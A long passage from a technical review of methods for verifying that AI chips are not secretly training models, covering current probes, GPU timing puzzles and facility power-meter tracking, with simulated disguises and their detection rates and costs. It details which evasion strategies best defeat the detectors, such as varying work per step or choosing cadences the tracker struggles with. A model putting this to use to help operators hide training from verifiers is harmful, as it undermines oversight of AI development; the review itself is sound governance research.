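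Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes evasion substantially harder than against chip counters, where detection of diluted LoRA fell to 42.6%. I don't think the comparison shows this, because Rahman and Tajdari's evader knew how the classifier worked, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp didn't tune their disguises against their own classifier. The counters don't need long recordings either, since Rahman and Tajdari's pooled accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second ones. The probe's clearer advantage is that the operator doesn't supply its readings.

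### A rule made for one disguise

Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update fills only about 1% of a five-second recording, or 50 milliseconds. The random forest's features describe the whole recording, so such a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the event itself, a brief dip in the signal. They measure it as

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level).

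If the signal is usually at 100 and briefly falls to 32, the depth of the dip is 0.68, which is typical of the diluted LoRA recordings. The rule changes a label from inference to training when the depth exceeds a threshold and most of the signal in the dip is at low frequencies. The second condition is meant to exclude moments when the chip is idle.

With the rule, the classifier caught at least 98% of diluted LoRA, even when its training data contained none. This is weaker evidence than the other held-out results because the people who wrote the rule had seen diluted LoRA, even though the random forest had not, and they designed the rule around the dip this disguise leaves. The result shows that they could fix a known weakness, but it is little evidence that the classifier would catch a disguise without the dip. The dip comes from how the usual optimizer uses memory, and training doesn't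 strictly require using memory that way.

The rule's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold just high enough that the rule mislabelled none of their honest inference and non-AI recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added false alarms. A live server might cause more, because its current could dip briefly while it waits for requests.

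Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, they chose the number of batches so that a whole cycle would fit into five seconds. An operator has no reason to keep cycles that short. If updates came once a minute, about 11 in 12 five-second recordings would contain none, and so would lack the best evidence for both the forest and the rule. A verifier who recorded continuously would still capture every update, but could also misclassify any of the 11 other recordings each minute.

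### What the disguises cost

On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the operator lost between 28% and 69% of training throughput, measured in training tokens per second against undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model. A two-week run would take almost three weeks at a 28% loss and six and a half weeks at a 69% loss. Finishing in two weeks despite a 69% loss would require more than three times as many chips.

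How much an operator loses by using diluted LoRA depends on the baseline. Undisguised LoRA is generally much faster than full fine-tuning, so an operator who already wanted to use LoRA would lose more throughput than the table shows. For an operator who wanted full fine-tuning, LoRA also restricts how the model can change, which throughput doesn't measure.

Disguises that reduced throughput more weren't always harder to detect. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect but reduced throughput by only 34%, compared with 42% for throttling and 48% for dilution. An operator for whom LoRA was good enough would have had no reason to use either of the others.

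These figures are the slowdowns from four particular programs, and nobody has shown that they are the smallest possible. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't try to reduce the slowdown while keeping detection low. The decoy inference also served no real customers, so an operator who had some might recover part of the loss. But they measured speed on a single chip, not the quality of a finished model, and a disguise could slow training more in a large run where many chips have to wait for one another.

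### The same detectors on new recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp published all 1,610 recordings, and Kimpson used them to rebuild two versions of the classifier, one trained only on honest work and one trained on the disguises too. His copies weren't exact, and his honest-work version was right on 91% of the original recordings, compared with 97% for the original classifier. He then applied both versions to recordings he had made of another H200 workload, using the same kind of probe but a lower sampling rate.

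In three of his runs, a small language model trained on a chip that was also serving another program's inference, and the chip switched between the two. The version of the classifier trained on honest work caught every sample from two of these runs and none from the third, in which neither program paused to keep to a fixed share of the chip's time. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs, but it also flagged every sample of ordinary prefill as training.

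That false alarm is surprising, because all the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data was prefill. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, while theirs had at least 4 billion, and his instruments filtered the signal differently. His tests can't show which difference caused the false alarm. The 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models in one set of recordings didn't carry over to another set from the same type of chip.

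### Puzzles for a chip nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, published in February 2026, considers a harder case for the verifier. The operator may have altered both the chip and its host computer, and the verifier has no sensor in the building. The verifier can still send the chip puzzles, and the answers should arrive late if the chip is busy with other work.

Three of the four tests use puzzles that load different parts of the chip. In the first, the chip guesses inputs to a scrambling function until the output is a small enough number. Solving times depend on luck and vary widely, so the verifier needs many measurements. The second puzzle is a long series of squarings, each of which uses the previous result, and its solving time is much more predictable. The third multiplies matrices to load the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of a language model's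 arithmetic.

The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and sent it challenges at random times. To answer, the chip had to read the data in an unpredictable order. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the chip's. When the researchers also ran a language model with 72 billion parameters, the chip's memory couldn't hold both, so part of the random data moved to the host, and the delay revealed the move.

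Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but all the language models in its experiments were running inference. Training would presumably delay the answers too, so a late answer doesn't show whether training or inference caused the delay. The memory test might restrict training by occupying the memory it needs, but it would also leave honest servers short of memory, and an operator can keep some of the data structures that training uses on the host.

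The verifier also can't easily tell which chip solved the puzzle. The researchers propose checking for tiny rounding differences that depend on the type of chip. This would expose an answer from a different type of chip, but not one from another chip of the same type. The researchers consider this limitation acceptable, but it is a serious gap for a treaty because an operator could have an undeclared chip of the same type answer instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that such tests still run on hardware the operator controls.

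The puzzles also take resources from honest work. Running any of the first three continuously slowed inference noticeably and increased power use. The memory test had little effect on either, but its 60 GB is most of the memory on a standard H100.

### A probe on every chip

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe covers one chip. In Rahman's budget on Manifund, a probe of this type costs $150, so 10,000 of them would cost $1.5 million, which is little compared with the price of 10,000 AI chips. Labour would probably be the larger expense, because someone would have to open each server to fit the probe and return whenever the operator replaced a chip. The H200 in these experiments is a card with its own power cable, but many data-centre chips get their power through a shared board and may have no separate cable to clamp.

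A verifier could fit probes to only some of the chips, but the operator would see which ones and could train on the rest. Random inspections would help if inspectors could move the probes faster than the operator could move the job, but that seems unlikely. Nobody has published a test of a single probe on several AI chips at once.

Rahman's planned experiments may clarify some of these problems. Thermal cameras and microphones wouldn't need to fit around a power cable, and his six graphics cards would let him record several chips training together. But the cards are Nvidia RTX 3090s, an older gaming model, so he would still have to repeat any promising result on data-centre hardware.

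Tampering remains possible even if the operator never touches the probe, because the operator owns the power supply on one side of it and the chip on the other. The probe also misses some of the current. Kimpson notes that the card draws part of its power through the slot connecting it to the host. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a deployed probe would need its own protection against tampering. Protecting the probe is still easier than protecting the counters, because the verifier can design the probe and doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to change its chips.

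The operator also has reasons to distrust the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical traces to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide work among their parts. Recording less detail might not prevent such attacks. The classifier worked almost as well at 38,000 samples a second, but that is not much slower than the 47,000 at which Maia and colleagues recovered network designs from magnetic readings.

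A sealed device could analyse the signal on site and send out only its verdict. This would protect the operator's secrets better, provided both sides trusted the device. But if the device deleted the recordings, the verifier couldn't reanalyse them with a better classifier after learning of a new disguise.

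## Simulated detection from a facility's power meter

A verifier who can't fit a probe to every chip could put one meter on the cable that feeds the whole building. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method for finding a large training run in the readings of such a meter. They assume the facility's operator is a white-box adversary who knows the detector, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification. The operator controls everything behind the meter but can't tamper with the meter. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they tested the method on simulated ones.

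### Why synchronous training puts a line near 1 Hz

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) had already modelled the power draw of training, because large swings in demand can destabilise an electricity grid. In that model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each training step, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange gradients. The building's power draw is therefore roughly a square wave that repeats once per step.

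A power spectrum breaks a signal down into cycles of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. A cycle that repeats at a steady rate appears as a narrow peak, called a line. For a square wave, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the amplitude of the main line as

A = (4P/π) × sin(πD),

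where P is half the swing in power and D is the share of each cycle spent at high power. With a swing of 30% and a D of 0.675, the middle of Ko and Zhu's range, A is about 16% of the run's peak power. At one step per second, the line is at 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second.

Similar lines exist on real grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of recordings by the electricity company Dominion that contained a cycle near 0.40 Hz. The changing workload of data centres caused the cycle, which at first looked like a grid stability problem.

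The line depends on many chips waiting for one another. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, it drew about 370 watts, and the training steps changed that by only a few watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning on several machines, the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of machines, as it would if their power rose and fell together. If each machine's power varied independently, the total for 100 machines would vary only about ten times as much as the power of one.

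The line also moves, because one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes over a day shift throughput by another 1% to 2%. In Ko and Zhu's model, step lengths vary slightly around a fixed average. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in that average.

### Following the line

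A detector that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency will miss a line that wanders, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows the line as it moves. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured the strength of the signal in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. For each frequency, they computed a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in that frame. A contrast of 0 means the strength equals the median, and 3 means it is about 20 times the median.

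A path through the recording picks one frequency in each frame. To score a path, the detector adds up the contrasts along it, subtracts a penalty each time the path changes frequency, and divides by the number of frames. The score of the recording is the score of its best path:

V = max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ] / n.

L(kⱼ, j) is the contrast at the frequency chosen in frame j, n is the number of frames, and |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of positions the path moves between consecutive frames. The penalty λ is 1 per position.

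This invented example has three frames and three neighbouring frequencies:

| Frequency | Training, frame 1 | Training, frame 2 | Training, frame 3 | Serving, frame 1 | Serving, frame 2 | Serving, frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 Hz | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.88 Hz | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

In the training example, the line rises by one position per frame. The readings along a path that follows it add up to 3.0 + 2.8 + 2.6 = 8.4. Subtracting a penalty of 2 for its two moves gives V = 6.4/3 = 2.13. The best path that stays at one frequency scores only 1.40. In the serving example, the strongest readings are so scattered that a path through all three would total 3.6 but incur penalties of 4. The best path stays at 0.94 Hz and scores 2.1/3 = 0.70.

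A full recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best one without trying them all. It works through the frames in order and, at each frame, keeps only the best path to each frequency. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, which 1% of their simulated honest recordings exceeded.

### An operator who hides nothing

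In the simulated facility, one main job accounts for 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is serving if the operator is honest and training if the operator is cheating. The tracker therefore has to detect a large training run at a site where small ones are also running.

The tracker detected every run when the cadence drifted moderately and 96% of runs at the largest drift. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a small drift and 23% with a moderate one. Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark detector that used the average spectrum of both kinds of simulated facility, which no real verifier would have. It detected every run, so lacking this information lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most 4 percentage points.

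The 1% false-alarm rate in these tests is approximate because it comes from only 200 simulated honest recordings, two of which were allowed to exceed the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

The meter can be modest, but it must meet three conditions:

- It must take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.
- Each reading may average the power over at most half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%, because each reading covered about one whole step and cancelled the swing.
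- The equipment between the chips and the meter must not filter out the cadence. When it removed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

Some instruments on the grid are already much faster than this. Cheerla mentions recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second.

Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast signals. A cycle at 1.2 Hz, read twice a second, looks the same as a cycle at 0.8 Hz, and the tracker finds it there. But faster oscillations from other equipment would also appear in the band. Cheerla describes one at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that came from a data centre's backup power equipment and lasted about two hours. In two instantaneous readings a second, it would look like a cycle at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz, a range where training cycles often fall. A meter with a sharp filter would avoid this, but Kimpson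 and colleagues calculate that it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

### Eight disguises

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the line, each at several strengths. The table gives the lowest detection rate for each disguise. It has two rows for variation in the work per step because they later tried a second form of it. Extra time is the increase in time per training token, which they measured on one A100 for four of the disguises. Extra compute is the increase in compute needed to reach the same loss.

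| Disguise | Lowest detection rate in five minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between steps | 76% | 159% more time |
| Drifting cadence | 97% | 356% more time at a strong setting |
| Varying the work per step, with a higher average | 45% | 267% more compute |
| Varying the work per step, with the same average | 27% | 93% more compute |
| Irregular boundaries between steps | 100% | not measured |
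| A different cadence within the search band | 100% | not measured |
| Gentler changes in power within a step | 100% | not measured |
| Higher power during the gradient exchange | 100% | only an upper limit measured |
| A smaller share of the facility's power | 100% | not measured |

At their stronger settings, seven of the eight disguises hid many runs from fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings in the original sweep. Making the changes in power more gradual did not hide runs from either kind of detector, because it removes the faster components of the square wave but leaves the main cycle. Varying the work per step lowered the tracker's detection rate the most, because it makes the length of each step unpredictable while the chips stay busy.

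The tracker scored 100% when Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run to as little as 20% of the total power. But they gave the rest to the other training and fine-tuning jobs instead of to serving, and the tracker may have responded to the cycles of those jobs. In a separate test, they mixed a training run half and half with unrelated work, and three other classifiers caught it every time. Neither test shows how well the tracker would find a small training run behind a large amount of serving. The researchers also tested each disguise alone, so a combination could work better.

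A better detector might catch some of the missed runs. Kimpson and colleagues tried a version that adds up the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one. In a new set of simulations, detection rose from 45% to 61% for the first form of work variation and from 28% to 36% for the second.

### What uneven steps do to learning

An operator can vary the work per step by changing how many small batches go into each update (gradient accumulation). The chips are never idle, so they process as many tokens per second as before, but the model learns less from the same number of tokens.

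McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why. A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. If an update uses a batch of size B, it achieves a fraction

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that an exact gradient would give. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how noisy single examples are. Progress per example is therefore proportional to 1/(B + B_noise).

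In the test by Kimpson and colleagues, an ordinary step used 8 small batches and the noise scale was about 14. In a step with 64 small batches, the model would learn less than a third as much from each one, because the rate is proportional to 1/(14 + 64) instead of 1/(14 + 8). The first form of the disguise contains many such long steps.

They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens and compared its loss with that of honest training. The first form of disguise needed 267% more tokens to reach the same loss, plus or minus 33 points. The second needed 93% more, or 81% more after they tuned the optimizer settings separately for honest and disguised training. Since the second form hides more and needs fewer extra tokens, a cheater would have no reason to use the first.

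How this cost changes with scale is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues used the formula above to predict a cost of 163% for the first form, well below what they measured. The same calculation gives only about 24% for the second form, roughly a quarter of the measured cost. The formula assumes that the operator adjusts the learning rate to suit each batch size. When Kimpson and colleagues tried one such adjustment, the cost rose to 116%, so the formula may leave out a real difficulty. A more skilled operator might also find a way to train with uneven steps at a lower cost.

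The overhead also depends on the size of the ordinary batch relative to the noise scale. If the noise scale were 128 small batches instead of 14, the formula would predict an overhead of 53% for the first form and about 8% for the second. Larger runs may be closer to this case. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size, beyond which bigger batches save little time, grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that it grows mainly with the amount of data. McCandlish and colleagues predict that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale.

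Experiments with constant batch sizes suggest the same thing. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best achievable loss changed by no more than about 0.004 when the batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Those runs did not vary the batch size from step to step, so they are only weak evidence. But an operator with a lot of data could keep its ordinary batches well below the critical size, and the penalty for the disguise might then be much less than 93%. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty at frontier scale is an open question.

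### From five-minute samples to a whole run

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per sample and 288 samples a day, an honest facility has a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a day (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸), so a single alarm is almost useless as evidence.

Suppose a verifier monitors 100 facilities, one of which hides a training run behind the second form of work variation. At a detection rate of 27%, the cheater sets off about 78 alarms a day, while the 99 honest facilities set off about 285 in total. Almost four in five alarms are false, but the cheater still stands out because each honest facility sets off only about three. The verifier needs a rule for deciding when a facility has set off too many alarms.

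Kimpson and colleagues used a test that works like a series of fair bets against the facility's honesty. First, they compare each sample's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated honest samples:

p = (1 + number of honest samples that scored at least as high) / 5,001.

A small p means that samples from an honest facility rarely score so high. The verifier converts p into a multiplier, e = 1/(2√p), starts with a total of 1, and multiplies the total by e after every sample. At an honest facility, e averages 1, so the total also stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit holds however long the verifier watches, provided that samples are independent and the comparison data accurately represent honest facilities.

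A sample with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by about 0.71, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A sample more extreme than all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by about 35. Two such samples in a row are enough to raise an alarm, so an operator who hides nothing could be caught within ten minutes.

The simulation included 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation. The test caught 68% of runs with the first form within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the second form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 2,000 simulated days at an honest facility, it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%.

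#### Runs the test would never catch

Of the 26 runs that escaped detection for a day, 25 would probably never have been caught. An honest facility's total shrinks by about 18% per sample over the long run, because the many ordinary samples outweigh the few high ones. A disguised run's total grows over the long run only if the run produces enough high scores to reverse this. If one sample in 20 had p = 0.001 and the rest looked honest, the total would still shrink.

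Counting alarms over 30 days might catch some of these runs. For 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker detected training in 2% of samples or fewer. At exactly 2%, a run would produce about 173 alarms in 30 days, compared with 86 from an honest facility. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a difference, but the verifier would have to know that facility's honest false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 2% instead of 1%, the run would produce as many alarms as honest work. A run that the tracker flags in only 1% of samples can't be caught by counting alarms, because an honest facility would produce just as many.

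The 87% detection rate is also an average over runs whose cadences Kimpson and colleagues drew at random. Runs with cadences between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz were the hardest to detect, with alarms in only 1% to 7% of samples. An operator who knows the detector could aim for that range. If the 200 runs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, about 80 of them fell within it. If most of the 26 undetected runs were among those 80, the operator would evade detection about one time in three, compared with one in eight across all runs.

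### Loads that look like training

The tracker looks for a regular schedule, and other work can have one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that weren't training a model:

- a full training step whose result is thrown away
- the computation of gradients without an update
- a non-AI program that alternates between high and low power
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- a server that receives its requests in regular bursts

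Three classifiers had perfectly separated simulated training from ordinary serving. All three labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

This result follows largely from the simulation's design. The discarded training step has the same simulated power draw as real training, so no analysis of the readings could separate the two. A more detailed sensor wouldn't necessarily help. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, for example, relies mainly on the optimizer update, which a program can run and then discard.

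A cheater gains nothing by pretending to train, so the practical risk is that honest operators will be wrongly flagged for training. Kimpson and colleagues expect that servers dedicated to prefill or working through a large backlog of documents may have a training-like power cycle. They also found that the A100's own power management produced a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the chip's load varied. This cycle should matter less in a large facility, because the controllers of 10,000 chips would be out of step with one another. Their combined cycle would be only about 100 times as strong as one chip's, while synchronous training would produce one 10,000 times as strong.

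A verifier could list the known lines at each facility and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with lines from their own instruments. But an operator who knew the list could choose a cadence that matched one of them.

Permitted training causes a similar problem. If a facility is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, the tracker will find lines from those runs too, and a line doesn't show how much computation a run has used. Kimpson and colleagues show in their companion paper that the facility's total energy use only weakly limits that amount.

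### Where the simulation may mislead

The tracker can separate training from serving in the simulation partly because Kimpson and colleagues gave only training a regular cycle. The evidence for that cycle is better than the evidence that serving has none, because Ko and Zhu based the training cycle on published measurements. They had no public data from the newest facilities, though, and real power swings may be larger than theirs. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop in power at large clusters at 80% to 95%.

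Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, because they expected it to be small-scale and to run elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues therefore wrote their own model of it, which they haven't checked against measurements. They gave it large fluctuations to make the test harder. But the tracker compares each frequency with the median for its frame, so irregular noise doesn't affect it much, however strong the noise is. Genuine inference with a regular rhythm would be a harder test.

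Researchers could now check part of this with *LLM-PowerTrace*, which records inference power ten times a second, fast enough to reveal any cycle in the tracker's band. But the recordings are of individual chips, and *From Servers to Sites* shows that a facility's power also depends on how prefill, decoding and idling line up across many chips.

#### Slower training steps

The tracker searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it looks for steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Ko and Zhu chose cadences of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz because grid reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Other sources describe slower steps. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes steps of one to ten seconds.

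A training run at the draft treaty's limit could easily have steps that repeat too slowly to fall within the search band. With 20 tokens per parameter, which Bergsma and colleagues describe as roughly the most efficient ratio, 10²⁴ operations would train a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. If each batch contained 4 million tokens, a step would take about 5.5 seconds on 1,000 H100s, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The steps would repeat at 0.18 Hz, below the band, even if the operator did nothing to hide the run.

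The tracker might still catch such a run, because a square wave also has weaker lines at multiples of its main frequency, and several would fall within the band. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. They also argue that an operator who slows the training steps by enlarging the batches will eventually make the model learn less efficiently.

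At this scale, training may start to lose efficiency only at large batch sizes. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula for the batch size at which training needs 20% more data, which other researchers fitted to a model with 302 million parameters. For training on 1.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 13 million tokens. Each step would then take 18 seconds, so a 16-second frame wouldn't contain a full step.

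Kimpson and colleagues also exclude training in which the chips aren't synchronized, and operators who use energy storage to smooth the power before it reaches the meter. Smoothing may not need new equipment, since *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software alone removed the power pulses from a very large training cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

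## Power smoothing and mixing training with serving

Operators already smooth the power swings of large training runs to protect the electricity grid, and they run training and serving on the same clusters to keep expensive chips busy. Both practices make training harder to recognise from its power draw, but a verifier can't treat either as a sign of cheating because operators have ordinary commercial reasons for them.

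### Why grid operators object to training

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. *EasyRider*, a Stanford paper on power smoothing, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while the chips communicate. A fast gas turbine might change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so it can't follow a load that drops by 28 MW within milliseconds and soon rises again.

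The frequency of power swings can do more harm than their size. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, analysed power readings from a large production training job and found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Grids have natural frequencies in this range. Regions joined by long transmission lines tend to oscillate below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation in the grid.

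In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove such an oscillation with a force of about 200 MW, and the oscillation stopped only when the unit went out of service. Choukse and colleagues write that the event caused no serious disruption, but *EasyRider*, apparently describing the same event, reports damage to generators hundreds of miles away.

Utilities have responded by limiting how fast a large load may change and how strongly it may oscillate. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes a move towards such limits in the conditions for connecting to the grid. An example limit from Choukse and colleagues covers frequencies from 0.1 to 20 Hz. That range includes the whole band that the tracker from Kimpson and colleagues searches, so an operator who complies with such a limit also weakens the line the tracker follows.

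### Filler computation and power floors

One remedy is to give the chips other work while they wait. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta's engineers describe a program that runs alongside training and performs meaningless arithmetic, drawing up to 800 watts per chip. The program backs off when its own instructions slow down, because that suggests training needs the same circuits. It slows training by less than 3%, and an engineer can turn it on with a single setting. This software removed the power pulses from a very large cluster, though the paper gives no figure for any remaining power cycle.

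Choukse and colleagues built a similar program called Firefly, which checks the chip's activity every millisecond and slows training by less than 5%. The monitoring also needs many CPU cores. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a lighter way to monitor the chip. Software repeatedly sends the chip a tiny task and times the response, which is slower when the chip is busy. The software can react to a change in about 5 milliseconds. Google Cloud builds smoothing into the compiler for its own chips. The compiler spreads activity more evenly around the points where chips synchronise, and Google reports a negligible loss of performance.

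These slowdowns are far smaller than the 93% extra compute required by the most effective disguise in the power-meter simulations. In those simulations, though, raising the power during the gradient exchange never hid a run. One possible reason is that the simulated facility also ran eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. At an honest site, noisy serving would partly hide the power cycles of those jobs, but a perfectly flat main job would leave them visible. A real site without such jobs might look quite different.

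Nvidia's GB200 chips can also smooth their own power. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level (the floor), and how long the chip should hold that level after its work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, using readings from their production job, energy use rose by 10.5%. That is the highest floor available, and brief peaks can reach 110% of rated power, so swings of 20% of rated power can remain and the training line shrinks but doesn't disappear.

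The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, while Oracle puts the life of the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks at only one to two years.

When several jobs share a site, the operator can instead delay some of them by a few seconds, so that one job's peaks coincide with another's dips. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes this because it needs no storage and doesn't interrupt running jobs. The method wouldn't help if a single job filled the site.

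### Levelling a 100 MW run

Filler wastes energy, which a store can avoid by charging when the chips draw little power and discharging when they draw a lot. Suppose a training run draws 100 MW, but drops to 70 MW for 0.3 seconds of each second. Its average draw is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW.

To keep the grid's supply steady at 91 MW, the store must absorb 21 MW during each dip and return 9 MW the rest of the time. The energy it cycles is

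21 MW × 0.3 s = 9 MW × 0.7 s = 6.3 MJ,

or 1.75 kWh, about what a 2-kilowatt heater uses in 50 minutes. But the store has to absorb this energy at 21 MW. The battery in the *EasyRider* prototype can discharge at up to 2.4 times its capacity per hour. If a larger battery could charge at the same relative rate, it would need a capacity of 8.75 MWh to handle 21 MW, which is 5,000 times the energy in each cycle. The power rating therefore sets the cost, and slower training steps hardly matter. If each step took 22 seconds and had the same proportions, the store would have to cycle 38.5 kWh, still less than half a percent of that battery's capacity.

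Capacitors are better suited to short swings. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store 65 joules per chip. Meta's site has 83,000 chips and a capacity of 150 MW, or about 1.8 kW per chip with everything else included. At that rate, the 100 MW run would use about 55,000 chips, and their capacitors would hold 3.6 MJ, a little over half of what full levelling requires.

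Nvidia tested its own new power supplies while training a language model. It reported that peak draw from the grid fell by 30% and that variations in input power were "largely eliminated". Utility Dive quotes Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, who called the technology "a moderate big deal" but noted that it was limited to Nvidia's high-end systems.

The *EasyRider* prototype combines a battery with a filter made of capacitors and coils. It can supply 10 kW, and its parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, smoothing 100 MW would cost $35 million. The paper estimates the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a rack of GB200s. The prototype uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity, and the battery would last between about ten and sixty years, according to a model of battery ageing, depending on how deep and frequent the swings are.

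Filler would be cheaper at first. Filling every dip in the example takes an average of 9 MW, which costs about $2.2 million over 100 days at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Either method slows training little or not at all. A cheater could choose between them for the same ordinary engineering reasons as any other operator.

A flat power trace therefore doesn't show whether an operator intended to hide training. An operator who declares only serving has less reason to smooth its power draw, because requests reach different servers at different times. But the racks may come with capacitors in their power supplies, and Meta's cluster can host either training or inference.

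Smoothing that satisfies a utility doesn't necessarily hide training from a verifier. *EasyRider*'s control rule lets through about 1.6% of a cycle at 1 Hz, which in the example would shrink the line at the cadence from an amplitude of about 15 MW to 0.25 MW. A meter that takes twenty readings a second with random errors of about 0.5%, similar to the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, could still detect a steady line of that size within 16 seconds, provided that cooling equipment and other loads were quiet at the same frequency. An operator who wanted to hide training could pay for more exact smoothing, but it would have to meet a much stricter standard than the grid's.

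### Where to put the meter

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that when an energy store smooths a site's power draw, a verifier should measure the power between the store and the chips, where the load still swings. The verifier can also meter the store itself, because a store that levels the supply perfectly must offset every swing in the chips' draw. In the example, the store takes in 21 MW and then gives out 9 MW, so its flow changes by 30 MW every second, exactly as much as the chips' draw.

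This works well for a battery near the facility's main supply, but less well or not at all for other kinds of smoothing:

| Kind of smoothing | Where it happens | Where a power meter can still find the cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Battery for the whole site | Near the grid connection | Behind the battery, or on the battery's own connection |
| Battery for one rack | In or beside the rack | Between the battery and the chips, or on the battery's own connection |
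| Capacitors | Inside the rack's power supplies | Between the power supplies and the chips |
| Power floor | On the chip | Anywhere, but with a smaller swing |
| Filler computation | On the chip | Nowhere, if the filler matches every dip |

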